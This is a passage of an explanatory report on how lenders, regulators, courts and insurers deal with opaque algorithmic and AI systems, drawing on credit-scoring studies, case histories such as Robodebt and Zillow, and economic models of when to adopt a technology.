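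| Source of the four reasons | Look-alikes accepted, complex models | Applicants accepted after changes, complex models | Look-alikes accepted, logistic regression | Applicants accepted after changes, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by contribution to high risk | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

For complex models, the best SHAP tools gave meaningful reasons, while LIME did little better than chance. For logistic regression, LIME did better than SHAP on the test that changed the inputs. A lender therefore can't assume that a tool it trusts on its old logistic regression scorecard will work on a neural network.

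SHAP tools that ranked inputs by the size of their effect and ignored its direction did worse on complex models, probably because they counted favorable inputs as reasons for refusal. A long, clean mortgage record, for example, may have a large effect on an applicant's score, but the effect is to raise it. A lender whose tool is set to ignore direction could send thousands of misleading letters.

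Different tools often gave different reasons for the same refusal. For complex models, two of the better SHAP tools agreed on an average of 1.8 of the four inputs, compared with 2.4 for logistic regression. Some of this disagreement was over details. One tool might list payments that were 30 days late and another payments that were 60 days late, but a refusal letter would probably describe both as late payments.

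In a separate task, each company had to find changes that would get a refused applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, the tools suggested an average of eight changes, which would have been enough for 80% of applicants. For XGBoost, they suggested an average of 62 changes, which would have been enough for only 36%. The most successful tool would have got 98% of applicants approved by XGBoost, but it suggested an average of 235 changes per person. About a quarter of all the changes proposed for XGBoost were larger than any the researchers had seen people make in a year.

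These results may make complex models look worse than they are, because many of the 3,000 applicants were far from approval. The companies also couldn't turn their findings into the plain sentences that applicants receive, because the credit bureau had hidden the descriptions of some inputs. Nobody knew the true reasons for each refusal, so the researchers could only compare the tools with one another, with random choices and with closely related inputs.

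Even accurate reasons for individual refusals tell a lender only part of what it needs to understand. Blattner and Spiess warn that a short list of inputs may leave out how a model behaves in unusual situations. Some tools could identify inputs that accounted for much of the change when a model was applied to data from another period. This helps a lender work out what went wrong, but only once it has the new data.

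The study also found that explanations were a poor guide to repairing unfair models. When companies removed the few inputs that contributed most to differences between racial groups, the models became significantly less accurate and hardly any fairer. Building models with automated searches for both accuracy and fairness worked much better.

### Banning complexity or auditing it

A regulator worried about models that nobody can follow could allow only simple ones, or allow complex ones and audit them. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021, last revised May 2024) presents a mathematical model of this choice.

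The lender predicts whether each applicant will repay and wants its predictions to be as accurate as possible. It measures accuracy by the average of

(y − f(x))²

where x is the applicant's credit file, f(x) is the predicted chance of repayment, and y is 1 if the person repays and 0 if not. The regulator would prefer somewhat different scores, p(x), perhaps because it cares more about recessions or about differences between racial groups.

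The regulator can't read the lender's model. It can only summarize the model by finding the simple weighted formula, using a few inputs, that comes closest to the lender's scores. It then announces what the weights in this summary must be, and the lender may use any model that produces them. The lender's best response is

score = (regulator's preferred weights × audited inputs) + (everything else in the lender's own model)

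The regulator controls only the part of the score it can see and leaves the rest to the lender. If the regulator bans complex models, the lender can use only the simple formula. The regulator then controls the whole score, but everyone loses the information that the formula leaves out.

When the two disagree about how to score the same people, an audit is better for the regulator if

unexplained part of (f − p) < unexplained part of p

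Here f is the lender's ideal score, and the "unexplained part" is the average squared error left after fitting the best simple formula. The left side is the disagreement that remains after the audit. The right side is the loss from a ban, because even the regulator's ideal score may be too complex to express in a simple formula.

Banning complex credit models is inefficient when the lender's aims are close to the regulator's. Suppose a ban would leave the lender with a simple formula that misses 20 units of useful variation in the regulator's ideal score. With a complex model, the lender's disagreement with the regulator amounts to 8 units, and an audit removes 6 of them. The error is then 20 under the ban and 2 under the audit. The regulator should prefer the ban only if more than 20 units of disagreement would remain after an audit, which is impossible when there are only 8 to begin with.

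A ban can even create a conflict between the regulator and the lender. Suppose the regulator cares most about low-income applicants and the lender cares about all applicants equally, but both want accurate scores. A flexible model can score low-income and other applicants accurately, so neither the regulator nor the lender objects. A simple formula has to compromise between the two groups, and the regulator and lender then disagree about the compromise. This argument assumes the lender has enough data to score every group well, which it may not have for people who rarely get loans.

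### Looking where the disagreement is

Blattner and colleagues also conclude that the regulator does better to examine the inputs that account for most of the disagreement, even if they matter little to the average score. Many explanation tools instead identify the inputs that account for most of a model's behavior.

One example uses two facts about an applicant, a past default and a credit line secured on a home. The lender and the regulator agree about past defaults but not about credit lines. In good years, having a credit line suggests that a borrower is reliable, but in a recession it suggests the opposite. The lender scores the credit line by its average effect, while the regulator wants it to count against the applicant. An audit of how the model treats past defaults may reveal more about the scores in general, but only an audit of how it treats credit lines removes the disagreement.

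For a regulator concerned about racial differences, the ideal score is

p(x) = f(x) − [λ/(2m(1 − m))] × (m(x) − m)

where m is the majority group's share of all applicants, m(x) is its share among applicants with the same credit file, and λ is how much the regulator cares about the gap in average scores. The lender and regulator disagree most about files that are unusually common in one group. The regulator should therefore audit the inputs that best predict which group someone belongs to, which may not be the ones that best predict default.

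### What the credit data show

In the 2023 version of the paper, Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model was an XGBoost model with 518 inputs, while the simple model and the audits used five inputs each. The team assumed the lender would approve anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying, and used names and addresses to estimate who belonged to a minority.

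| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates between majority and minority applicants | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.6 points | 0.093 |
| Simple | 1.8 points | 0.110 |
| Complex, general audit | 0.9 points | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted audit | almost 0 | 0.103 |

The targeted audit nearly closed the gap. Compared with the unrestricted model, the audited model's error was still 10% higher, but limiting the lender to a simple model raised the error by 18%. Both the regulator and the lender would therefore prefer the audited model to the simple one.

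The team also considered a regulator who cares only about a recession. They assumed that 50,000 people whom card companies had recently refused would all default in a bad economy and all repay in a good one. In the bad economy, the complex model's error was 0.156 with the targeted audit and 0.178 without an audit, compared with 0.196 for the lender's simple model. The simple model did better in the good economy, with an error of 0.104 compared with 0.125 for the audited complex model.

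The lender in this test gives the good economy four times as much weight as the bad one. With that weighting, its error would be about 0.131 using a complex model with the targeted audit and 0.123 using a simple model it chose itself, so it would prefer the simple model. It would prefer the audited complex model only if the regulator designed the simple one, which would then have an error of about 0.142. The claim that complex models with audits are better for everyone therefore depends on who chooses the simple model.

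This work is more about a conflict of aims than a hidden flaw. The regulator knows in advance where it disagrees with the lender, and the lender knows how well its model predicts, but neither would think to audit an input that nobody suspects. The regulator also sets its conditions before the lender uses the model, so the lender can't weigh a possible fine against its profits the way Zhang's store did.

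### The duty to give reasons in the United States

Two laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, require lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. As Blattner and Spiess explain, a lender doesn't have to reveal its formula or use any particular method to find the reasons, and regulators discourage giving more than four. Lenders usually translate a model's inputs into standard phrases, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". If a model uses hundreds of inputs, those few phrases leave out much of what it did.

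The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used two circulars to try to settle how these laws apply to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022) took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also told lenders to check the accuracy of any post-hoc explanations they use. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) said that a lender can't just tick the closest phrase on the bureau's sample forms if the real reason is something else.

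The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both. According to the Maine Credit Union League's *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it would not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

Both laws remain in force after the withdrawal, so a lender still has to give reasons, and a court could still adopt the circulars' interpretation of that duty. But lenders no longer have the bureau's official view of how the duty applies to complex models. Cautious lenders will probably carry on as before, though others may expect the bureau to scrutinize their letters less closely.

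### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

The European Union's Court of Justice interpreted a similar duty in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company, had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that rating. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions.

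The court ruled that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed account of every step. The company might comply by telling her to what extent different data would have changed the result. If it believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh the company's interests against hers.

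A company could therefore publish every weight in its network and still fail to comply. The court's suggestion resembles the task on which explanation tools did worst in the FinRegLab tests, which was to find changes that a person could make within a year. The suggestion is less demanding, because the company need only describe how different data would have affected the result. Credit scoring is also a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, but the EU has postponed the duties for such uses until December 2027.

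### How American supervisors treat bank models

Bank supervisors care more about whether a bad model could lose the bank money than about the refused applicant. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to check the reasoning behind each model, compare its predictions with results, and have qualified people who had not built it question its assumptions. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017. The guidance became the basis of model risk management at American banks, and it was easier to follow for a scorecard than for a neural network.

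On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for not following it. They can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

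The new guidance allows for models whose reasoning nobody can fully check. The agencies accept that, for some models, using "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory. For example, a lender could compare its network with a logistic regression on the same applicants and study the cases where the results differ. The agencies still regard complexity as a source of risk, and they expect closer oversight of models that affect larger portfolios or more important decisions.

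Banks normally validate a model before using it, but the agencies allow for cases in which a bank has an urgent business need to use one sooner. In those cases, they recommend paying closer attention to the model's limitations, telling the people affected about them, and limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Such limits make the first use similar to a pilot.

SR 26-2 covers ordinary statistical models and most machine-learning models, including a neural network that predicts default from tables of data. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The agencies explain in a footnote that these technologies are new and changing quickly, and leave each bank to choose suitable controls. The guidance therefore doesn't cover a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and recommends a decision,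 even though it may be harder to explain than the neural network. A bank that uses such a model still has to give the applicant reasons.

The OCC addressed part of this gap on November 4, 2026, with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service, and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The OCC does not ask banks to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

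Under the framework, examiners may grade a system by what could happen if it fails, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the system. The OCC points out that a simple program that can start payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

In the waiting rule, this means paying most attention to L, the possible loss. That is sensible because a bank can usually estimate the damage from a failure better than the chance of one. But two systems with the same L may deserve different treatment if one is more likely to have a hidden flaw, or if its flaws are harder to find.

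### Slower adoption or different models

The rules seem to have done some of both. Blattner and Spiess describe developers who choose a model that can supply the explanations they will have to give. Some build interpretable models. Others use machine learning but require each input to affect the result in only one direction, so that more missed payments can never make an applicant look safer. This restriction makes the model's decisions easier to defend and can prevent some absurd mistakes. A similar restriction on the pneumonia network would have stopped it from treating asthma as a sign of low risk.

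Zhao and Cochran report that some lenders' models use far fewer inputs than the models in the study. Some lenders have adopted machine learning but kept to traditional credit records, because they worry about handling the compliance problems of a new method and new data at the same time. Their gains may be smaller than those in the study, which used many inputs to make its predictions as accurate as possible.

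Small lenders may have delayed adopting machine-learning models for reasons that have little to do with explanation. They would have to change their systems, and some doubt that they could manage any such model. Vendors can supply the missing skills, but the lender may then be unable to inspect the model. Relaxing the duty to give reasons would do little to help a lender that can't afford the staff to manage a model.

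Neither study measured how much the rules delayed adoption. Researchers could compare banks with nonbank online lenders. Both have to give applicants reasons, but SR 11-7 applied only to banks, so a difference between otherwise similar firms might show the effect of supervision. Researchers could also check whether banks just below $30 billion in assets changed their models more after April 2026 than banks just above it. They would have to record which models each bank used as well as whether it used machine learning, because most surveys would show no change if a bank replaced a restricted XGBoost model with an unrestricted one.

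## Who pays when a poorly understood system fails?

When a faulty system harms people outside the organization that deployed it, the share of the loss the organization pays depends on who notices the fault, what they can prove and whether an insurer pays. Public records of large failures in Australia, the Netherlands and the United States show where the money went.

### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government introduced an automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to find people it believed it had overpaid in welfare benefits. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. If a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work and properly claimed benefits for the other six, the system assumed an income of A$1,000 every two weeks all year, so the student appeared to have hidden earnings while on benefits.

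The government first expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this scheme, which it later expanded. According to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*, the savings target reached A$4.7 billion, but the scheme saved only A$406 million and wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, put the cost of running the scheme and winding it up at A$971 million. The net cost was about A$565 million, which a minister read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

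The public cost has grown since the commission reported in 2023. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, plus A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. These sums bring the net public cost to more than A$1 billion. Victims who chose an individual assessment will not be paid until at least mid-2028. The Sun Malaysia's *Australia agrees record 309 million payout for robodebt victims* reports the inquiry's finding that the scheme caused multiple suicides.

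Any clerk could follow Robodebt's calculation, so opacity did not cause the failure, and a law that allowed only interpretable models would not have stopped it. Officials ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal, and the government kept it going until November 2019 despite heavy public criticism from 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary from Australia's banking regulator. The commission found it remarkable "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality", as Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports. Robodebt began as a pilot, but a pilot can't show whether a debt is lawful unless it includes legal advice. The government could have understood the flaw quickly, but it let the hoped-for savings override the warnings.

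### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for benefits, and staff checked those with the highest scores without seeing the reasons for the scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the country's data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

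The model influenced who came under suspicion, and its opacity probably helped to hide the discrimination, but a rule that anyone could read caused most of the financial harm. Parents who couldn't document a small part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Many came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used, not a score. In 2017 an in-house lawyer advised the authority to compensate one group of parents, but managers did not act on the advice. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until 2019.

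The Dutch government expected its work against fraud to pay for itself through the benefits it recovered. Instead, it had spent about €6.9 billion on redress by the end of 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of official answers to parliamentary questions. All of this came from general public funds, and the government has made €11.6 billion available in total. The data protection authority's €2.75 million fine over the use of nationality only moved money from one part of the state to another.

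The government has spent about €158,000 for each of the 43,753 recognized victims. Victims had received an average of about €40,400 each when the main assessment was complete. Part of the difference paid for debt relief, further damages and other support, but identifying the victims was also expensive. A quick first check rejected 14,805 parents whom a fuller assessment later recognized as victims. Courts set deadlines for 17,937 decisions, and the office in charge missed 14,083 of them. An organization that counts only compensation may therefore greatly underestimate its possible loss.

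### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell. It wanted growth more than savings, and aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month. In November 2021 it announced it would close the business. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back, and it predicted another $240–265 million of losses in the next quarter (Zillow Group, 2021). The division lost $881 million before tax that year, according to Zillow Group's full-year results. The company also planned to cut about a quarter of its staff.

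Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021) reports that Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible". The company's main valuation model used a neural network. Zillow Group's annual report, *Zillow 10-K*, gives a median error of 7.26% for homes that were not for sale, so half of those estimates were off by more. Such errors are harmless to someone browsing a website, but they cost a buyer money because owners accept offers that are too high and refuse ones that are too low. If half of a company's offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, and owners accept only the high ones, the company overpays by 5% on every home it buys.

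Investors who sued Zillow blamed its managers more than its model. According to court orders attached to the company's Supreme Court petition (Zillow Group, 2026), the investors alleged that managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% to catch up with rivals, and that purchases more than doubled in one quarter. They also alleged that Zillow cut contractors' pay, so many refused the work and unrenovated homes piled up.

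By a rough calculation, the managers' higher offers could explain most of the loss if every home had received the largest increase, 7%. The orders describe a write-down of up to $569 million on nearly 18,000 homes, or about $32,000 each. Zillow was planning to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, an average of $400,000, and 7% of that is $28,000. But the orders don't show how many homes received that increase, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true. Zillow has agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash to end the case (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*), but a court must still approve the deal (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*).

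On this evidence, Zillow seems to have failed mainly because it didn't check its results before expanding. A home takes months to renovate and resell, and the company doubled its purchases before it could see what the earlier homes would sell for. Understanding the network might have helped, but limiting purchases until enough homes had sold would have contained the loss even if nobody understood the network.

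### Why famous failures can't give a failure rate

People know about these failures because they were so large, so they can't be used to estimate how often such systems fail. If three comparable systems failed, the rate would be 10% if organizations had adopted 30 of them and 1% if they had adopted 300. With the break-even probability of 6.9% from the worked example, a company should wait for a perfect study in the first case and deploy immediately in the second. To find the real rate, researchers would have to list systems when organizations adopt them and follow every one, including those nobody writes about.

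When Zillow overpaid for homes, its shareholders bore most of the loss and the sellers kept the gain. The company therefore lost more than society as a whole did, so it had a strong financial reason to be careful. In Australia and the Netherlands, the victims bore the loss for years, and taxpayers bore much of it afterward. The officials who approved the schemes paid none of the settlement money.

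### How much of the loss comes back

When a company harms people outside it, the share of their loss that it eventually pays is roughly

(chance that victims find out and claim) × (chance that they can prove it) × (share of the harm a court awards)

Suppose these are 50%, 40% and 80%. The company would then pay for 16% of the harm. In the worked example, it would wait for a perfect study only if it had to pay for more than two thirds. Even if every claimant could prove their case, the company would pay for only 40%. Robodebt's victims got a letter demanding money, but a rejected loan applicant may never suspect that anything went wrong.

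Opacity mainly makes fault harder to prove. In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Investigators could trace Knight Capital's trading losses to the server that a technician had missed, but nobody can trace a neural network's wrong decision to the weight that caused it. The developer may also have trained and tested the network as any competent developer would. The company that used the network can blame the vendor, the vendor can blame the way the company used it, and hiring experts to find out who is right may cost more than the claim is worth.

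### The European Union's new liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for injured people to prove their claims about products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. As under the 1985 law it replaces, an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

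Suppose an insulin pump uses a neural network to choose doses, and a patient collapses from low blood sugar. If the patient has a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the pump was defective. If it complies, the patient may receive a billion weights and thousands of pages of test results, and still be unable to show what went wrong. The court then presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided that

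- technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and
- the patient shows that the defect or the link is likely.

One example of this difficulty in the directive's preamble is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can still rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the patient's illness explains the collapse better than the dose does. A manufacturer that understands its network can do this much more easily, so the law gives understanding a commercial value it didn't have before.

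However, the directive also lets a manufacturer escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge at the time made it impossible for anyone to discover the defect. A company might argue that nobody could have found a flaw buried in a large network. The defense depends on what scientists could have discovered, not on what the company knew, so it should weaken as methods for studying networks improve. Countries can also remove the defense for some products.

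The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it would not help a person wrongly refused a mortgage or the investors who sued Zillow. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers, so an organization that only uses a system will usually face claims under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims against users of AI systems, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

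### The position in the United States

American law has no general presumption of this kind. Product liability is mostly state law, and many states require plaintiffs who blame a product's design to show that a safer design was feasible. For the insulin pump, an expert might have to train a different network and show that it would have chosen a better dose without endangering other patients. Courts sometimes let a jury infer a defect from an accident that wouldn't normally happen without one. This helps if the pump delivers all its insulin at once, but less if the dose is only somewhat too high.

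Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to go ahead against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after a 14-year-old user died by suicide. The parties later settled, so no higher court decided the question.

American claimants can usually demand far more of an opponent's internal documents before trial than European claimants can. Emails and ignored test results are the best evidence against a company that knew about a flaw, but they help very little when nobody knew. American law may therefore deal fairly well with a private company that behaves as the Australian officials did, but badly with one whose network has a fault that no one understood. Juries can also award punitive damages, which could make up for victims who never sue. But courts generally reserve these for malicious or reckless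 conduct, and if a company pays for only 16% of the harm, awards would have to average more than six times the actual damage to make up the rest.

A company that pays damages may try to recover them from its vendor, but contracts often limit how much it can recover. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, warns banks that vendors cap their liability at 12 months of fees. Under such a cap, a bank that pays $500,000 a year for a system could recover at most $500,000 of a $150 million loss. The vendor therefore has little financial reason to study the model.

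### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Companies often expect their insurance to cover such losses. General liability policies pay when a business injures someone or damages property, and many American insurers base them on standard wording from Verisk, a data company. American Banker reports that since January 1, 2026, this wording has included optional clauses that exclude generative AI. By late 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had also asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. Berkley's clause would exclude claims over any actual or alleged use of AI.

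Berkley's broader exclusion would apply to the lender's credit network, but Verisk's clauses would not, because the network predicts defaults and doesn't generate text. Even without an exclusion, a general liability policy might not cover a wrongly refused loan, since the refusal isn't an injury or property damage. The lender would need to check its professional liability policy instead.

Lawsuits over generative AI in the United States grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a report by MIT and the insurance broker Gallagher Re, cited in American Banker. That is nearly an elevenfold increase, but few people used generative AI in 2021. Some of the best-known cases are about copyright in the training data, which has little to do with whether anyone understands the model. The growth explains why insurers are nervous, but it doesn't measure how often systems fail or what each failure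 costs, which insurers need to know.

The insurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI models since 2018, and Armilla began selling AI policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025. Armilla tests a model first and pays if it later does much worse. A policy might pay if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. The insurer can price this risk from test results without anyone having to explain how the chatbot works. Such a policy may miss the most expensive failures, because a chatbot can give one disastrous answer and still be right 95% of the time.

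### Can insurers put a price on opacity?

An insurer could in theory charge more to cover systems that nobody understands, just as it charges more to cover a building without sprinklers. Companies would then see the cost of opacity before they deployed a system. But insurers know how much sprinklers help from long records of fires, and they have no similar records of how much it helps to understand a system.

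Insurers would need data on many systems to tell whether opaque ones cause serious losses more often. Suppose 2% of opaque systems cause a serious loss each year, compared with 1% of systems that their owners understand. An insurer would have to follow about 2,300 systems of each kind for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual statistical threshold. Someone would also have to decide which systems their owners really understood, and many companies would have replaced their models by the time the results arrived.

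Insurers also need failures to be separate. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 lenders, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. It expects to pay $100 million. If the lenders use unrelated models, it will pay more than $200 million less than once in 500 years. If they all rent the same model, and one flaw would affect them all, it faces a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. Assume that holding money in reserve costs 5% a year:

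| | Reserve needed | Yearly premium per lender |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models | $200 million | $110,000 |
| One shared model | $10 billion | $600,000 |

The premium rises more than fivefold, although each lender's chance of a loss hasn't changed. A lender that uses its own poorly understood network might even pay less than one that rents the same well-understood model as everyone else. Premiums would therefore depend at least as much on how many companies share a model as on how well anyone understands it. Many insurers would rather exclude the risk than hold $10 billion against it.

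### Waiting or going uninsured

An exclusion might persuade a company to wait until it knows more, but it might also lead the company to deploy without insurance, especially if the company is too small to pay for the damage. Suppose the company in the worked example is legally responsible for the whole loss but has only $60 million. The table compares having no insurance with full insurance at a premium equal to the expected loss, which is $15 million for a system that nobody has studied:

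| | Deploy now | Wait for a perfect study |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $39 million | $35 million |
| Insurance that costs nothing extra after a successful study | $30 million | $35 million |
| Insurance at the same price either way | $30 million | $20 million |

Without insurance, the company deploys the system now instead of waiting to study it. With insurance, it waits only if the insurer charges less when the study is done. If the insurer charges the same price either way, waiting is even less attractive than it was without insurance, because the company pays for the study and the insurer gets the benefit.

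A company with more than $100 million would wait even without insurance, because it has enough to lose. An exclusion is therefore most dangerous when it applies to small companies that can do a lot of damage. A government could require such companies to carry insurance, as most governments do for drivers, and a large customer could make it a condition of a contract. Either requirement would work much better if insurers could tell a good study from a poor one.

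A company may also be uninsured without knowing it. Insurers usually add exclusions when a policy is renewed, and a manager who doesn't read the new clauses won't delay adoption or set money aside. The standard exclusions are less than a year old, and liability claims can take years to appear, so many of these companies will learn about the exclusions only when they need the coverage.

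## How do governments weigh the value of waiting?

Companies that pay for only part of the harm they do will often deploy too early, so a government may want to slow them down. It can restrict an AI system until it is better understood, or it can let companies use the system and intervene if it causes harm. Restricting the system early gives up savings, but intervening later may be too late to prevent irreversible damage. A rule can also be expensive to reverse, so a government may have reason to postpone the rule instead of the technology.

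### Waiting for news about a technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) presents a mathematical model of how fast a society should adopt a powerful new technology. The economy has many sectors, which all start with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have very harmful uses, with a 20% chance in the paper's example. If it does, the harm is discovered at an unknown date, after 20 years on average. Every sector that switched then tries to go back, but half of them are stuck with the new technology forever. The damage in those sectors grows with the technology's power. For example, a better tool for spreading disinformation does more harm when misused.

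A sector should switch when

yearly gain from switching > (chance of a disaster this year) × (chance of being stuck) × (lasting loss from being stuck)

Suppose 20 years have passed without a disaster and the new technology produces 13% more than the old one. Those 20 years have lowered the estimated chance that it is harmful from 20% to about 8%, and the chance of a disaster in the coming year is about 0.4%. In a sector where the damage would equal the new technology's output, being stuck with it would cost about 50 times a year's output in today's money. The expected loss is 0.4% × ½ × 50, or roughly 11% of a year's output, which is less than the 13% gain, so this sector should switch. In a sector where the damage would be three times the output, the expected loss is about 44%, so it should wait.

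Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting with the safest sectors, and should speed up over time. Each time the estimated chance of harm halves, society can accept roughly twice as much potential damage, which opens more sectors to adoption than the previous halving did.

The surprising result is about growth. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and Acemoglu and Lensman compare new ones that improve by 2.6% and 3.8%. Their formula gives these shares of sectors that should have switched:

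| Years | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | less than 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Society should start using the faster technology about nine years sooner than the slower one, because it overtakes the old technology by a useful margin earlier. But society should take almost 60 years to spread the faster technology to every sector, compared with a little over 40 for the slower one.

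This happens mainly because the damage grows along with the technology. At an interest rate of 4%, a permanent loss that starts at $1 a year is worth $71 today if it grows by 2.6% a year, and $500 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth also raises the technology's benefits, but most of those lie far in the future, so a society that waits a few years still gets nearly all of them.

The result depends on the damage being permanent and larger than the benefits. If the damage were smaller, faster growth could justify faster adoption, and Acemoglu and Lensman accept that the same could be true if regulation prevented misuse. The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. The 20% chance of disaster, for example, is double the median chance of existential catastrophe that AI experts gave in a survey.

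Companies in the model switch too early because they count only their own share of the damage. In one example, a company counts the square root of the damage, so it treats a loss of four times its output as a loss of twice its output. By the same formula, every sector would then switch within about 30 years for the slower technology and 40 for the faster one.

A government could correct this by taxing each company that uses the technology an amount equal to the expected damage the company ignores. Twenty years in, a company that counts two of those four units would owe about a third of what it could produce with the old technology. If no disaster occurred and society learned quickly enough, the tax would later fall toward zero. However, the government would have to know the damage in each sector. A single tax rate can delay adoption but can't change who adopts first, which matters if the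 most dangerous uses are also the most profitable. In that case, a government may do better to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date and let the others choose.

### Learning by using it

In that model, people learn about the harm as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that people discover the harm only by using the technology, and that the chance of discovering it equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. A government that forbids AI for a year would therefore learn nothing about the harm during that year.

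Suppose that using AI everywhere brings $10 million of benefits each year for two years, but also does $40 million of damage each year if it is harmful. The government values next year's money at 90% of this year's. A government that cannot learn more about whether AI is harmful should allow it only if the chance of harm is below 25%.

If the chance is 30%, using AI loses $2 million on average in the first year, but it also shows whether AI is harmful. If AI can still be withdrawn, the government stops in the bad case and continues in the good one. The second year is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = $6.3 million, and the two years together are worth $4.3 million. The government should accept the first year's expected loss for the sake of the information, as long as the chance of harm is below about 39%. (The formula in the January 2024 draft has a sign error and would put this limit at 61%.)

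A study outside the market, which Gans calls "lab learning", can make waiting better than immediate use. If a year of study were certain to reveal any harm, waiting would be worth the full $6.3 million, and the government should wait. If the study might miss the harm, waiting is better only if the study has at least a 75% chance of finding it.

The government also has to be more careful if it can't withdraw AI from the places that have adopted it. The table shows the share of the economy that should use AI in the first year:

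| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If adopting AI cannot be reversed, an optimistic government should keep part of the economy from adopting it, while a slightly pessimistic one should allow some use that it would otherwise forbid. Both governments end up running something like a large pilot.

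Gans argues that lab studies work best when lab conditions resemble real use, as they do for many drugs and building materials. They work less well when people change their behavior in response to the technology. For instance, a lab study could show that a chatbot answers a student's questions correctly, but not whether students who rely on it for years stop trying.

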